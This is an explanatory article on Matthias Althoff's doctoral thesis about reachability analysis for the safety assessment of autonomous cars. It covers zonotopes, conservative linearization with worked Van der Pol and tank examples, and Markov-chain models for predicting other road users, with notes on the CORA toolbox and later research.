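# Matthias Althoff's doctoral thesis on reachability analysis and the safety of autonomous cars

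## The thesis and the two safety questions it asks

*Reachability Analysis and its Application to the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars* (2010) is the doctoral thesis of Matthias Althoff, an engineer at the Technical University of Munich. Reachability analysis is a family of methods for working out every state a machine could reach from its current one. Althoff extends these methods to harder kinds of systems, adds probabilities, and applies them to a driverless car in traffic. He predicts where other road users will be over the next few seconds and how likely the car is to crash if it drives as planned.

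According to Althoff's *Curriculum Vitae*, he was a doctoral student from January 2006 to February 2010. Martin Buss was his supervisor and first examiner. The second examiner was Olaf Stursberg of the University of Kassel, who had co-written most of the papers the thesis is based on. Althoff submitted the thesis on 22 February 2010, the faculty accepted it on 7 July, and he graduated summa cum laude.

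Althoff did the work at Cognitive Automobiles, a research centre funded by the DFG, a German science funding body. Its researchers wanted to give cars some of the abilities of a human driver, such as recognising other road users and guessing what they intend. In such a car, one piece of software perceives the scene and another plans a path. Althoff's safety check tests the planned path before the car drives it, using the shape of the road, the obstacles, and the position, speed and type of each road user. The car drives the path if it passes; otherwise the planner tries a more cautious one, for instance by braking. The check repeats whenever new sensor values arrive, so it has to be quick. If it covers the next five seconds and new values arrive every half second, it must run ten times faster than real time.

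### What a reachable set can prove

A system's state is the list of numbers that describe its condition at one moment. In Althoff's introductory example, a chemical plant, the temperature of a liquid may be enough. An input is anything that acts on the system and may vary, such as the heating. The unsafe set contains every state the engineers want to rule out, which here means all temperatures above the boiling point. The reachable set contains every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states, under any allowed input and parameter values. Parameters are quantities like the tank's insulation, which engineers may know only roughly.

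As an example with invented numbers, suppose the liquid starts between 60 and 70 °C and the heater can warm it by 0 to 2 °C a minute. After ten minutes, the reachable set runs from 60 to 90 °C, so a liquid that boils at 100 °C cannot boil in that time at any heating rate in this range.

Now take a liquid that boils at 88 °C. A tank that starts at 70 °C and heats at full power passes that temperature after nine minutes, so the danger is real. An engineer could look for it by simulation, picking a starting temperature and a heating schedule, computing the resulting course of temperatures (a trajectory), and repeating. But if she draws the starting temperature evenly from its range and a new heating rate every minute, only about one run in 200 million ends above 88 °C, so a million runs would very probably miss the danger. This is why Althoff objects to simulation as a means of proof. It can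 prove a system unsafe by finding one bad trajectory, but it can't prove a system safe, because infinitely many trajectories always remain untried.

The objection to simulation has exceptions, and Althoff uses one of them. More heat never makes the tank colder, so a single run from the hottest start at full power gives the true maximum. Cars on a straight road have a similar property, so Althoff can bound a car's position and speed with just two simulations, one with full braking from the rearmost and slowest start and one with full acceleration from the foremost and fastest. Few systems have this property. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, a 2014 paper by Althoff and Dolan, gives the number of runs needed to try only the extreme cases as 2^(n+m+o) for n state variables, m inputs and o parameters. With twenty such quantities, that is about a million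 runs, and even these would miss inputs that vary over time and build up a resonance. Other researchers had found ways to prove safety from finitely many simulations, but only where they could bound how far neighbouring trajectories stray from each simulated one.

Computing the reachable set avoids the sampling problem, but exact reachable sets can be computed only for special classes of system. Althoff therefore computes an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains the true reachable set and may be larger. If the over-approximation does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the true reachable set, and the system is safe. In the tank example, a computed range of 55 to 97 °C would prove that a liquid with a boiling point of 100 °C stays below it, even though the true range is narrower.

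An overlap does not show whether the system is safe or unsafe. If the computation had returned 55 to 104 °C, the engineer could not tell whether the tank can exceed 100 °C or whether the computed range was too loose. (The tank actually reaches at most 90 °C.) The computed sets therefore need to be tight without being too slow to compute. Much of the thesis is about meeting both needs, using zonotopes, a kind of symmetric convex shape, as the sets and linearization to handle nonlinear systems.

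Althoff mentions barrier certificates as another way to prove safety. A barrier certificate is a function that is negative on all starting states, positive on all unsafe states, and never increases along any trajectory, so the system can never reach an unsafe state. Such a function is hard to find for a given problem, and Althoff uses reachable sets instead.

### Whether a crash can happen, and how likely it is

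Reachable sets show whether a system can enter an unsafe state at all, such as whether a car can crash. Althoff thinks this is often not enough. When an unsafe state is reachable, an engineer will want to know how probable it is, if only to choose the plan that makes it least probable.

Engineers usually estimate such a probability with Monte Carlo simulation. They specify how likely each starting state and input is, draw many of them at random, simulate each case, and take the share of runs that end in an unsafe state. If the true probability is p and there are N independent runs, the variance of the estimate is p(1−p)/N, which is at most 1/(4N). The typical error is therefore at most 1/(2√N), or half a percentage point with 10,000 runs. Halving that bound takes four times as many runs.

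Monte Carlo simulation can estimate a probability very well without answering the yes-or-no question of whether the event is possible. For the liquid that boils at 88 °C, it would put the probability of boiling at zero, which is very nearly right, but the liquid can still boil. Althoff and Magdici later noted the same problem for traffic in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*. With many probabilistic methods, they noted, a computed crash probability of zero does not mean that a crash is impossible.

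Althoff addresses the question of likelihood with what he calls a stochastic reachable set. At a point in time, this is the probability distribution of the system's state, and over a time interval it is the average of that distribution. The ordinary reachable set is then the region where the probability is above zero. Most other authors use "stochastic reachability" to mean the probability that a system ever enters the unsafe set. The two probabilities can differ, since a tank that boils in the fifth minute and has cooled by the tenth has entered the unsafe set but is no longer in it. They agree if the model keeps a system in the unsafe set once it has entered.

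In the chapter on cars, Althoff asks both questions about every planned path. If the positions that other road users can reach (their reachable sets) never overlap with those of the autonomous car within the prediction horizon, the few seconds he looks ahead, the path is safe for that long, provided that the sensors have detected every relevant road user. If they do overlap, he computes the probability of a crash using a Markov chain, a simplified random model of each road user. Because that model can leave out rare behaviour, he assumes a low crash probability instead of zero when the reachable sets overlap but the probability distributions do not. The thesis also contains methods for hybrid systems, whose behaviour switches between different laws (a heater controlled by a thermostat is one example), and "enclosing probabilistic hulls", which give an upper bound on the probability that a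 linear system is in an unsafe state.

### Two cars passing on an ordinary road

In his introduction, Althoff uses the example of two cars passing each other on a straight road to explain why probabilities are useful in traffic even when guarantees are available. Neither car has information about what the other will do. He computes all the positions that each car's centre of gravity could physically reach, and the two sets overlap, so a strict check has to classify this everyday scene as unsafe.

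The reachable sets of road users quickly overlap. Throughout the thesis, Althoff assumes that road users can accelerate at up to 7 m/s², a limit that represents tyre grip. A road user that can accelerate at that rate in any direction can be 3.5 metres off its straight-line course after one second, about the width of a lane, and 14 metres off after two. Earlier researchers had tried reachable sets on vehicles and mobile robots, and Althoff reports that planned paths were "too often evaluated as unsafe" because the sets of the other vehicles soon covered everywhere the autonomous car could go.

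Althoff grants that road traffic is inherently unsafe in the sense that any driver could swerve into an oncoming car on purpose. But most drivers cooperate, so a check that always allows for the swerve is too conservative to be useful. If the check finds every path unsafe, the planner can't use it to choose between them, whereas a crash probability lets the car adjust its plan to the size of the threat. In his example, an autonomous car has to pass another car before turning left. Their predicted positions overlap, so a crash is possible, and the autonomous car can lower the risk by slowing down.

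He reserves deterministic checks, those that use sets without probabilities, for traffic in which every vehicle is automated and broadcasts its planned path. Each car then has to allow only for small deviations from the plans it has received. In the passing scene the sets shrink to narrow strips that never touch, and the check classifies the scene as safe. A companion paper from the same year takes up this case: Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles for Coordinated Evasive Maneuvers*, compute how far a car may stray from a planned evasive manoeuvre because of disturbances and imperfect measurements. (The second Althoff is Daniel Althoff.)

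The argument is sound if a deterministic check must account for every physically possible motion, but that premise is unnecessary. One could instead compute only the positions each driver can reach while obeying the traffic rules. Each set of positions would then end at the edge of the driver's lane, so the check would find the passing cars safe without using probabilities.

Althoff's own probabilistic method relies on an assumption of this sort. He initially assumes that road users respect the traffic rules, and he gives them zero probability of being outside the lanes they may use. The deliberate swerve, which was the reason for giving up on deterministic checks, therefore also has zero probability in his prediction. Even the reachable sets in his chapter on cars generally extend only across the width of a lane. So the comparison in his introduction is a little unfair, because it sets a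 deterministic check with no assumptions about behaviour against a probabilistic one with quite strong assumptions.

Althoff had already explored the alternative in 2007, when he, Stursberg and Buss assumed in *Online Verification of Cognitive Car Decisions* that other drivers follow the rules. They proposed considering all physically possible motion only for a driver seen breaking the rules. Their example is close to the passing scene. An autonomous car travelling at 15 m/s steers around an obstacle while another car approaches in the opposite lane and is assumed to stay there. They found a crash probability of zero for the first three seconds and 0.01% for the fourth. Because they had built their Markov chains to include every possible motion, the zeros amount to a guarantee that the cars won't crash in the first three seconds, provided the other driver obeys the rules.

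A guarantee that assumes lawful driving does not cover a driver who swerves, and it is unclear what to assume about a driver once he has broken a rule. Althoff considers two policies in the thesis. The car could treat such a driver as reckless and drop every assumption about him, or it could drop only the rule he has broken and still assume, for example, that a speeding driver will keep to his lane. Althoff writes that a satisfying answer "is yet to be found". This difficulty applies equally to both kinds of check, so it is not a reason to prefer the probabilistic one.

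Motion along the lane is a better argument for them, because the rules restrict it much less. Take a car travelling at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. With the thesis's figures for braking and engine power, and no speed limit, after five seconds it could have stopped 14 metres ahead or be about 105 metres ahead and still accelerating. Any plan that puts the autonomous car somewhere in those 90 metres of lane at that moment fails a deterministic check, even if the other driver will almost certainly keep going at the same speed. A speed limit of 50 km/h would reduce the maximum distance to 70 metres, which still blocks a lot of road. Over one second, the same car's possible positions span less than 10 metres. How much a planner loses by insisting on guarantees therefore depends heavily on how far ahead they must hold. When Althoff later returned to deterministic checks in mixed traffic, first with Dolan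 and then with Magdici, he assumed lawful driving, and with Magdici he also kept the guaranteed horizon short.

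## Conservative linearization: enclosing every future of a nonlinear system

Good methods for computing tight over-approximations already existed for linear systems, whose rates of change are weighted sums of states and inputs, before Althoff began. But most machines are nonlinear. For example, water drains from a tank at a rate proportional to the square root of its depth, and a car's sideways speed depends on the sine of its heading. Althoff replaces the nonlinear system with a linear one for a short time step, bounds the difference between the two (the linearization error), and enlarges the result to include every effect this difference could have.

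Althoff, Stursberg and Buss first described the method in 2008 in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*. Han and Krogh had already linearized systems step by step, but they used a single error bound for all variables, so a large error in one variable loosened the bounds on the rest. Althoff and colleagues bound the error separately for each variable. They also allow uncertain parameters, split sets that grow too large, and store the sets as zonotopes.

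### Zonotopes

A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₑ called generators. Its points are all the sums

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₑgₑ, where each factor β may take any value from −1 to 1.

The rectangle that runs from 1.25 to 1.55 in one direction and from 2.25 to 2.35 in the other is a zonotope with centre (1.4, 2.3) and generators (0.15, 0) and (0, 0.05). A third, slanted generator would turn it into a hexagon. Every zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre.

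Computing the reachable states of a linear system takes two operations on sets, and both are fast and exact for zonotopes. Over a time step of length r, a linear system without inputs carries a state x to e^(Ar)x, where the matrix A describes the system. Multiplying the centre and each generator of a zonotope by e^(Ar) moves the whole set. The inputs contribute a second set, and the reachable states are all the sums of a point from the moved set and a point from the second. For zonotopes, this means adding the two centres and joining the two lists of generators.

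Describing the same sets by their faces would take far more numbers. In six dimensions, a zonotope with 30 generators takes 186 numbers to store, but it can have up to 285,012 faces.

However, the list of generators grows with every addition, so the program has to shorten it from time to time. Althoff keeps the longest generators and encloses the rest in a parallelotope, the higher-dimensional version of a parallelogram. This makes the set larger. When he reduced random eight-dimensional zonotopes with 16 generators to single parallelotopes, the increase in volume was equivalent to lengthening every edge of a cube by an average of 37%. He also noticed that replacing one generator with two copies of half its length can change the reduced set, even though it leaves the original set unchanged. He left this for future research. People still work on zonotope reduction, and a 2026 paper on the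 subject, *RAZeR*, cites the thesis.

### The loop

For each time step, the algorithm does the following.

1. It picks a linearization point near the middle of the states the system will pass through, by starting at the centre of the current set and following the system's motion for half a step. There it replaces the nonlinear equations with the first-order part of their Taylor series.
2. It computes the reachable set of this linear system, ignoring the linearization error. To cover the whole step and not only its end, it encloses the sets at the start and the end in one convex set, then enlarges that set to allow for curved trajectories and varying inputs.
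3. It widens the result by an assumed margin of θ·r in each direction. The user chooses θ, which says how fast the linearization error may make the set grow.
4. It bounds the linearization error over this widened set.
5. If the bound exceeds a permitted value derived from θ, it splits the starting set in two and repeats the step for each half.
6. Otherwise it treats the error as an additional uncertain input, which may take any value within its bound at any moment. It adds the states this input could produce and moves on to the next step.

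Althoff assumes a margin because the linearization error depends on which states the system reaches during the step, and those states depend on the error. He guesses a set that should be large enough to contain them, bounds the error over that set, and accepts the guess only if an error of that size would not push the system outside it.

If the system has uncertain parameters, the entries of A become ranges, and the algorithm uses methods for uncertain linear systems from earlier in the thesis. These methods are slower, as the tests below show.

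### Bounding the error

When a first-order Taylor series replaces a function, the Lagrange remainder gives the exact difference between them. For a function of one variable, it is half the second derivative, taken at some unknown point between x and the linearization point, times the squared distance between those two points. The unknown point is harmless if one takes the largest value the second derivative has anywhere in the set. Althoff does this for many variables at once. For the i-th state variable, the absolute error is at most

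l_i = ½ γᵀ max|J_i| γ.

The matrix J_i contains the second derivatives of that variable's rate of change with respect to all states and inputs, so it measures the equation's curvature. max|J_i| takes the largest absolute value of each entry over the widened set and all parameter values. The vector γ lists how far the set extends from the linearization point in each state and input, and γᵀ is γ written as a row. For a zonotope, γ is the distance from the linearization point to the centre plus the sum of the generators' absolute values, coordinate by coordinate. It is smallest when the linearization point is the centre, so the algorithm tries to place the point in the middle of the set.

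To find max|J_i|, Althoff uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. It never misses a possible value, but it can overestimate the range. For x between 0 and 1, it gives the range −1 to 1 for x − x, because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated.

Because γ appears twice in the formula, a set twice as wide has about four times the error. A larger error enlarges the next set, which then has an even larger error. Without a limit, this feedback can make the computed set grow until it is useless, even if the real system stays within a small region. Splitting works because a set half as wide has roughly a quarter of the error.

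### A worked example: the Van der Pol oscillator

The Van der Pol oscillator is a standard test case with two state variables:

x₁′ = x₂
x₂′ = (1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁

The system settles into the same repeating loop, called a limit cycle, from almost any starting point. Althoff's smaller test starts from the rectangle with x₁ between 1.25 and 1.55 and x₂ between 2.25 and 2.35. The time step is 0.02, and θ is 0.05 for both variables.

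The first equation is already linear, so its error is zero. In the second, the second derivatives are −2x₂ (twice with respect to x₁), −2x₁ (once with respect to each variable) and 0 (twice with respect to x₂). Their largest absolute values on the rectangle are 4.7, 3.1 and 0. With the linearization point at the centre, γ is (0.15, 0.05), so

l₂ = ½ (4.7 × 0.15² + 2 × 3.1 × 0.15 × 0.05) ≈ 0.076.

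With these settings the permitted error is about 0.054, so the algorithm has to split the rectangle. It tries each generator in turn. Halving the range of x₂ barely helps, since both halves still have errors above 0.06. Halving the range of x₁ brings the errors down to about 0.024 and 0.025, well below the limit, so the algorithm splits that range. These figures are for the starting rectangle alone. The algorithm applies the formula to the larger set that covers the whole time step, so its error bounds are higher.

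In this example, the bound is loose on the positive side. The true error in x₂′ on this rectangle ranges from about −0.074 to +0.002. The formula bounds the size of the error almost exactly but loses its sign, because it uses absolute values. The algorithm therefore allows for errors from −0.076 to +0.076, and almost half of that range never occurs.

### How the method performed

Althoff computed the oscillator's reachable set for a full cycle in 18.91 seconds, in MATLAB on a single-core desktop computer. At the end of the cycle, the set lies inside the starting rectangle. Every trajectory that starts in the rectangle therefore returns to it and can never leave the region that the computation covered.

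His second test uses a range of x₁ four times as wide, from 0.8 to 2. The error formula gives about 0.97 for this starting set, almost 13 times the earlier value. The algorithm had to track only about four times as many sets, because most of the error comes from x₁ and cutting the set into narrower strips along one direction was enough. The computation took 97.19 seconds. The program also saves work by discarding sets that lie inside ones it has already computed. This check is slow and slightly enlarges the sets, so the program runs it only once every 100 steps.

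Althoff used a second system to test how the method performs with many variables. The system is a row of water tanks, each emptying into the next, with a controller that adjusts the inflow according to the level in the last tank. He computed 100 time steps for rows of different lengths, first with the outflow parameters known exactly and then with each known only to within about 1%.

| Number of tanks | Time, known parameters (s) | Time, uncertain parameters (s) |
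|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.19 | 6.83 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 12.92 |
| 20 | 3.11 | 28.94 |
| 50 | 11.59 | 119.58 |
| 100 | 35.78 | 523.56 |

Increasing the number of tanks twentyfold multiplied the computation time by 30 with known parameters and by 77 with uncertain ones. Methods that divide the state space into a fixed grid could not handle a system this large, since even two divisions per variable would give 2^100 cells. The code had improved a great deal since the first paper, in which Althoff and colleagues needed 704 seconds for 30 tanks with known parameters.

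The tanks are an easy case, however. No set needed splitting in these runs, because the square root in the outflow equation is nearly linear at ordinary water levels. At a depth of 2 metres its second derivative is about 0.006, compared with up to 4.7 in the oscillator. Each tank's level also depends directly on only one other tank. The test therefore shows that the method can handle a hundred variables if the system is mildly nonlinear, but it gives little evidence about strongly nonlinear systems of that size. Althoff and colleagues had warned that the program might get stuck on highly nonlinear systems, such as chaotic ones.

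### Curved sets instead of splits

Splitting the set is computationally manageable if one variable causes most of the error. But if ten variables contribute equally, halving the set along each produces 2^10, or 1,024, smaller sets, each of which may need splitting again. In *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems using Conservative Polynomialization and Non-Convex Sets* (2013), Althoff set out to avoid this exponential growth.

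To solve this, he keeps the second-order terms of the Taylor series in the model and bounds only the remainder. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the set's width, so halving the width cuts the remainder to about an eighth. But a quadratic function can bend a convex set into a curved one, and enclosing the curved set in an ordinary zonotope would lose most of the added accuracy.

He therefore introduced polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products and powers of the factors β. For example, the points (β, β²), with β from −1 to 1, form an arc of a parabola. A polynomial zonotope can represent the arc exactly, whereas an ordinary zonotope that encloses it must also include points around it. Polynomial zonotopes require more computation per step. If no splits are needed, the computation grows with the fifth power of the number of variables, which is steep but not exponential.

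Althoff returned to the Van der Pol oscillator with a slightly different starting set and turned splitting off. The computed set grew without limit when he used ordinary zonotopes, but stayed tight for a full cycle when he used polynomial zonotopes. The polynomial zonotope computation took 23.2 seconds. Flow*, another program, which represents sets by polynomials plus an error interval, achieved similar accuracy in 46.1 seconds.

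A harder test was a strongly nonlinear biological model of ageing with nine variables. The original linearization method had to split its set after six of roughly 670 time steps. By the end it was tracking 98 sets, and it took 18,316 seconds, about five hours. The new method needed no splits and finished in 1,180 seconds. Even so, the model was a favorable case for linearization, because a single variable caused most of the error, so most splits were in one direction.

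### Power grids and a tighter error bound

Some systems must satisfy fixed constraints at every moment, in addition to equations that describe how they change. In a power grid, for example, the currents that meet at a node must always balance. In *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Differential-Algebraic Systems*, Althoff and Krogh extend linearization to such systems by also linearizing the constraints and using them to eliminate the extra variables. They apply the method to a standard test grid with 42 variables to check whether the grid returns to normal after a power plant briefly disconnects. With the 2008 error bound, they could not complete the first time step because the error estimate never converged.

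The new bound accounts for signs. On the oscillator's starting rectangle, it gives errors from about −0.076 to +0.024, a range one third narrower than before. The computation it requires grows with the fifth power of the number of variables instead of the third.

Althoff and Krogh also changed how the algorithm checks its guess, which closes a small gap in the thesis. In the thesis, Althoff converts the assumed margin into a permitted error with a formula that treats the error as constant during the step, which can make the permitted error slightly too large. In the oscillator example, a constant error of 0.054 in x₂′ would pass the check but widen the set by about 0.00107, more than the 0.001 margin that the error bound relies on. The newer algorithm guesses the error directly, computes the reachable set with that guess, and accepts the guess only if the error over that set is no larger.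 It also bases each guess on the error in the previous step, so the sets no longer have to allow for the largest permitted error throughout.

### Software and recent work

Althoff turned these methods into a MATLAB toolbox called CORA, short for Continuous Reachability Analyzer, which he presented in *An Introduction to CORA 2015* (2015). Users can exchange one kind of set for another without rewriting the reachability algorithm. The toolbox is still growing, and its *Manual* (Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary and polynomial zonotopes, systems with constraints, and newer features such as the verification of neural networks. The Python toolkit PyBDR also includes the 2008 algorithm, under the name *ASB2008CDC*, after its three authors and the conference where they presented it.

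Conservative linearization was still in use in 2026. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto et al., 2026) describes a friendly competition among six verification tools. In one task, a car follows a planned path under automatic control, subject to disturbances and measurement errors. The tools have to prove that the car hits nothing and stays on the road. CORA's team chose conservative linearization and completed the proof in 152 seconds. DynIbex took 573 seconds and JuliaReach 32, while the other three tools produced no result. JuliaReach solved an easier problem, though, because it cannot handle disturbances that vary over time and treated them as constant.

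For another task, a chemical reaction, the CORA team used a newer method that adjusts all its settings as it runs. This removes a weakness of the original method, which required the user to choose θ. Althoff called that choice "more or less arbitrary".

Other researchers have adapted the idea to systems whose equations are unknown. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) still combines a linear model with a Lagrange remainder but estimates both from measurements. The guarantee then requires sufficiently dense data and a limit on how abruptly the system's behaviour can change between states.

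*Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (Zhang, Niazi and colleagues, 2026) avoids linearization for systems with polynomial equations. It applies the equations directly to polynomial zonotopes with added constraints, so it needs neither interval arithmetic nor a remainder. "Exact" means that these set operations add no error of their own, but the computed set can still be larger than the true one if the model is uncertain.

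The competition task concerns how closely a car follows its own planned path, for which good equations exist. Other drivers' behavior is harder to put into equations, and Althoff's final method for predicting it does not depend on conservative linearization.

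## Predicting other road users with Markov chains

Predicting where another car will be requires a model of the car and a model of its driver. Althoff takes the car model from physics and builds the driver model from rules of thumb about how people use the accelerator and the brake. He turns both into Markov chains, which a computer can run much faster than real time.

A Markov chain has a finite list of states. At each step it moves to another state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. If the vector p(k) lists the probability of each state at step k, then

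p(k+1) = Φp(k).

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix Φ is the probability of moving from state j to state i. In one of Althoff's examples, which has three states, a chain in the first state stays there with probability 0.6 and moves to the third with probability 0.4. From the third state, it always returns to the first. A chain that starts in the first state is therefore in that state with probability 0.6 after one step and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76 after two.

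### From a moving car to a table of probabilities

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so Althoff divides their ranges into cells and treats each cell as a state. In his standard example, he divides 200 metres of road into 40 segments of 5 metres, and speeds up to 20 m/s into ten bands of 2 m/s, which gives 400 cells. He also divides the driver's acceleration command, which runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration), into six ranges, each with its own matrix Φ. Each time step lasts half a second.

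He describes two ways to fill in these matrices. The first is to run Monte Carlo simulations with starting points from one cell and commands from one range, and use the share of runs that end in each cell after half a second as the transition probability. The second is to compute the reachable set from the whole cell and use the share of the set's volume that lies in each cell.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a car is travelling at 10 to 12 m/s and a command adds 0 to 1 m/s in one step, with all values equally likely. The chance that the car ends above 12 m/s is exactly 25%, and simulation approaches this as the number of runs grows. The volume method gives 33%, because the reachable speeds run from 10 to 13 m/s and a third of that range lies above 12. It treats all reachable speeds as equally likely, although the car gets near 13 m/s only if it starts fast and accelerates hard.

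Simulation has a different fault, because it can miss unlikely moves. If the command adds at most 0.01 m/s, the chance of passing 12 m/s is 0.25%, and a hundred runs will probably miss it. The matrix then contains a zero for a move that can happen. The volume method never makes this mistake because it uses over-approximations, and Althoff calls the resulting chain complete. He also shows how to combine the methods by keeping the simulated probabilities, inserting a small value wherever a possible move appears only in the reachable set, and rescaling each column to sum to one.

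The cells also introduce an error, because after each step the chain records only which cell the car is in and treats every point in that cell as equally likely. A car at a constant 11 m/s covers 5.5 metres per step. From a random point in a 5-metre segment, it lands one segment ahead with probability 0.9 and two ahead with probability 0.1. After ten steps the real car is exactly eleven segments further on, but the chain gives this outcome a probability of only 39% and spreads the rest over nearby segments. Segments a quarter as long would reduce the typical spread from 4.7 to 1.9 metres but would require four times as many cells.

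The number of cells also limits the method to systems with few variables. With 30 segments per variable, two variables need 900 cells and five need 24.3 million. Althoff puts the practical limit at three to five variables. Giving the chain a memory also requires many more cells. A chain with 400 cells would need 160,000 to keep track of the previous cell as well as the current one.

Althoff describes a car on a lane with only two variables. He does the slow part, computing the matrices Φ, before the drive. They depend on the vehicle and not on the traffic, so he computes them once for each type of road user and stores them. In a test with 900 cells and five command ranges, he ran 500 simulations for each combination of cell and range, more than two million in all. Running the finished chain for ten steps took 0.06 seconds, because it only requires multiplying matrices that are mostly zeros.

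### From complete chains to accurate ones

Althoff began with the volume method. In *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars using Verification Techniques* (2007), Althoff, Stursberg and Buss described a conservative abstraction, meant to include every possible motion. They computed a reachable set from each cell, much as in conservative linearization, and turned volumes into transition probabilities.

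Althoff and colleagues also modelled the autonomous car as a Markov chain. Their model of its steering has five variables, so a single grid would have needed 67.5 million cells. But the variables influence each other in only one direction, with the turning motion determining the heading and the heading determining the position. They could therefore build a separate small chain for each part, using 6,900 states in total. Predicting 3.2 seconds of traffic took 0.88 seconds.

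In the thesis, Althoff drops both features. The autonomous car no longer needs a chain, because its planner has already fixed its path. For other road users, he takes the transition probabilities from Monte Carlo simulation alone. The chain may then miss rare moves, which he accepts because he computes the limits of each road user's position separately, from one run with full braking and one with full acceleration. On a curved road, these runs use the hardest braking and acceleration that the tyres allow there, and he can cap the speed at an assumed limit. The runs give the exact range of positions only if the possible starting positions and speeds form a rectangle, so that the road user could start at its foremost position and highest speed at the same time.

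### The car and its lane

Althoff assumes that each road user follows a path along a lane. At a junction there may be several paths, and other software in the autonomous car supplies the probability of each. He uses a fixed distribution for the sideways position, which puts cyclists near the kerb and cars near the middle of the lane. He treats this position as independent of progress along the path, so the probability of being at a given spot is f(s)·f(δ), where s is the distance along the path and δ the distance from it. The Markov chain therefore only has to model the position along the path and the speed. He recommends a different method for places without lanes, such as car parks and pedestrian zones.

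Motion along the path follows a model by Eidehall, who had worked on Monte Carlo methods for traffic risk:

s′ = v
v′ = a_max·u, when the driver brakes or v is at most v_sw
v′ = a_max·(v_sw/v)·u, when the driver accelerates and v is above v_sw

Here u is the command and a_max is the tyre-grip limit of 7 m/s². Above the switching speed v_sw, engine power limits acceleration more than grip does, and the maximum acceleration falls as speed rises. Althoff sets v_sw to 7.3 m/s for cars, 4 for trucks, 8 for motorbikes and 1 for bicycles. A car at 14.6 m/s, twice its switching speed, can therefore accelerate at no more than 3.5 m/s². Vehicles that stop do not reverse. Althoff compared the model with a detailed simulation of an Audi Q7 and found it accurate enough without air resistance.

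Turning and changing speed both use the tyres' grip. A vehicle travelling at speed v around a bend of radius ρ has a sideways acceleration of v²/ρ, and this combined with its acceleration along the path must not exceed a_max. In Althoff's example of a bend with a radius of 15.5 metres, cornering uses all the available grip at 10.4 m/s, or about 37 km/h.

### The driver

No differential equation describes what a driver will do next, so Althoff adds a second Markov chain for the commands. The full update is

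p(k+1) = Γ(k)Φp(k),

where p now has an entry for every combination of cell and command, 2,400 in the standard example. Φ moves probability between cells, and Γ then moves it between commands.

Γ has two ingredients. The habit matrix Ψ expresses the idea that drivers seldom change their acceleration abruptly. For a change from command β to command α, its unscaled entry is

1/((α − β)² + γ),

and Althoff rescales each column to sum to one. A small γ describes a steady driver and a large γ a restless one. With three commands and γ = 0.2, a driver on the middle command has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 for keeping it and 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83 for each neighbour. Dividing by the total of 6.67 gives 0.75 and 0.125.

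| New command | After braking | After the middle command | After accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.824 | 0.125 | 0.039 |
| Middle | 0.137 | 0.750 | 0.137 |
| Accelerate | 0.039 | 0.125 | 0.824 |

Based on habit alone, the model would eventually spread drivers almost evenly over all the commands, including full braking. Althoff therefore multiplies each row of Ψ by a priority λ for the new command and rescales the columns again. The priorities are initially motivation values, which measure how much drivers like each command. If a motivation value is higher than the constraint value η, the probability that the command is acceptable in the current situation, he lowers it to η and adds the excess to the next lower acceleration.

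If the motivation values are 0.1 for braking, 0.5 for the middle command and 0.4 for accelerating, a driver on the middle command accelerates at the next step with probability 0.11. If a bend ahead lowers η for accelerating to 0.1, the priorities become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the probability drops to 0.02. A command with an η of zero has probability zero, regardless of the driver's habits.

Because of the multiplication, drivers do not settle into the preferences Althoff gives them, a side effect he could not remove. In this example, without the bend, they end up braking 4% of the time instead of 10%, using the middle command 58% instead of 50%, and accelerating 38% instead of 40%.

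### Bends, other cars and junctions

Most of the model's information about traffic is in the constraint values. For bends and speed limits, Althoff simulates one step from the centre of each cell and checks whether the resulting speed suits that point of the road. Drivers differ in how hard they corner, so he repeats the check for several levels of acceleration and weights the results by the assumed share of drivers at each level. On the bend with a 15.5-metre radius, a driver who tolerates a fifth of the acceleration of gravity drives at 5.5 m/s, and one who tolerates half of it drives at 8.7 m/s.

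For a car following another, Althoff checks whether each command would still let the follower stop in time if the leader suddenly braked as hard as possible. If not, he gives the command a small probability instead of zero, to allow for inattentive drivers. He stores the results for all combinations of cells and commands in advance. During the drive, the autonomous car averages them over everything the leader might be doing.

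This averaging is a weak point. A real driver would brake if the leader were 10 metres ahead and carry on if it were 100 metres ahead, but when the two distances are equally likely, the model applies the same half-strength constraint to both. A chain that tracked both cars together would avoid the problem, but it would need four variables instead of two. Althoff acknowledges that he found no satisfactory solution.

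At a junction, Althoff places an imaginary stationary car at the crossing point, so that a driver who must give way slows down as if behind it. Once the driver is within about 10 metres, the model can let part of the probability move through the junction. If the probability of cross traffic is 0.3, for example, 70% of the probability in that zone moves through.

Lane changes get a formula of their own. The probability of starting one in a given step is

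(2/π)·arctan(b·c·σ_new/σ_current).

The two σ values measure how freely the driver could accelerate in each lane. The value c ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest when the lane change would not hinder the car behind. Althoff considers lane changes only for cars near the autonomous car, allows each of them one change, and ignores interactions between cars moving into the same lane.

In Althoff's example, b is 0.11. If both lanes are clear, the formula gives a 7% chance of a lane change in each half-second step, so about half of all drivers would change lanes for no reason within the example's five seconds. Althoff says that b has to come from traffic observations, and this calculation shows why. The formula also ignores whether a car has already begun to drift towards the next lane.

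### A straight road and a bend

Althoff demonstrates the basic model on a car that starts at 12 to 14 m/s on a road with a speed limit of 16 m/s. He uses the 400 cells and six command ranges described above to predict ten seconds of driving, once on a straight road and once on a road with a bend. On the second road, the predicted car slows down before the bend and accelerates after it. After about eight seconds, it has covered less ground than on the straight road.

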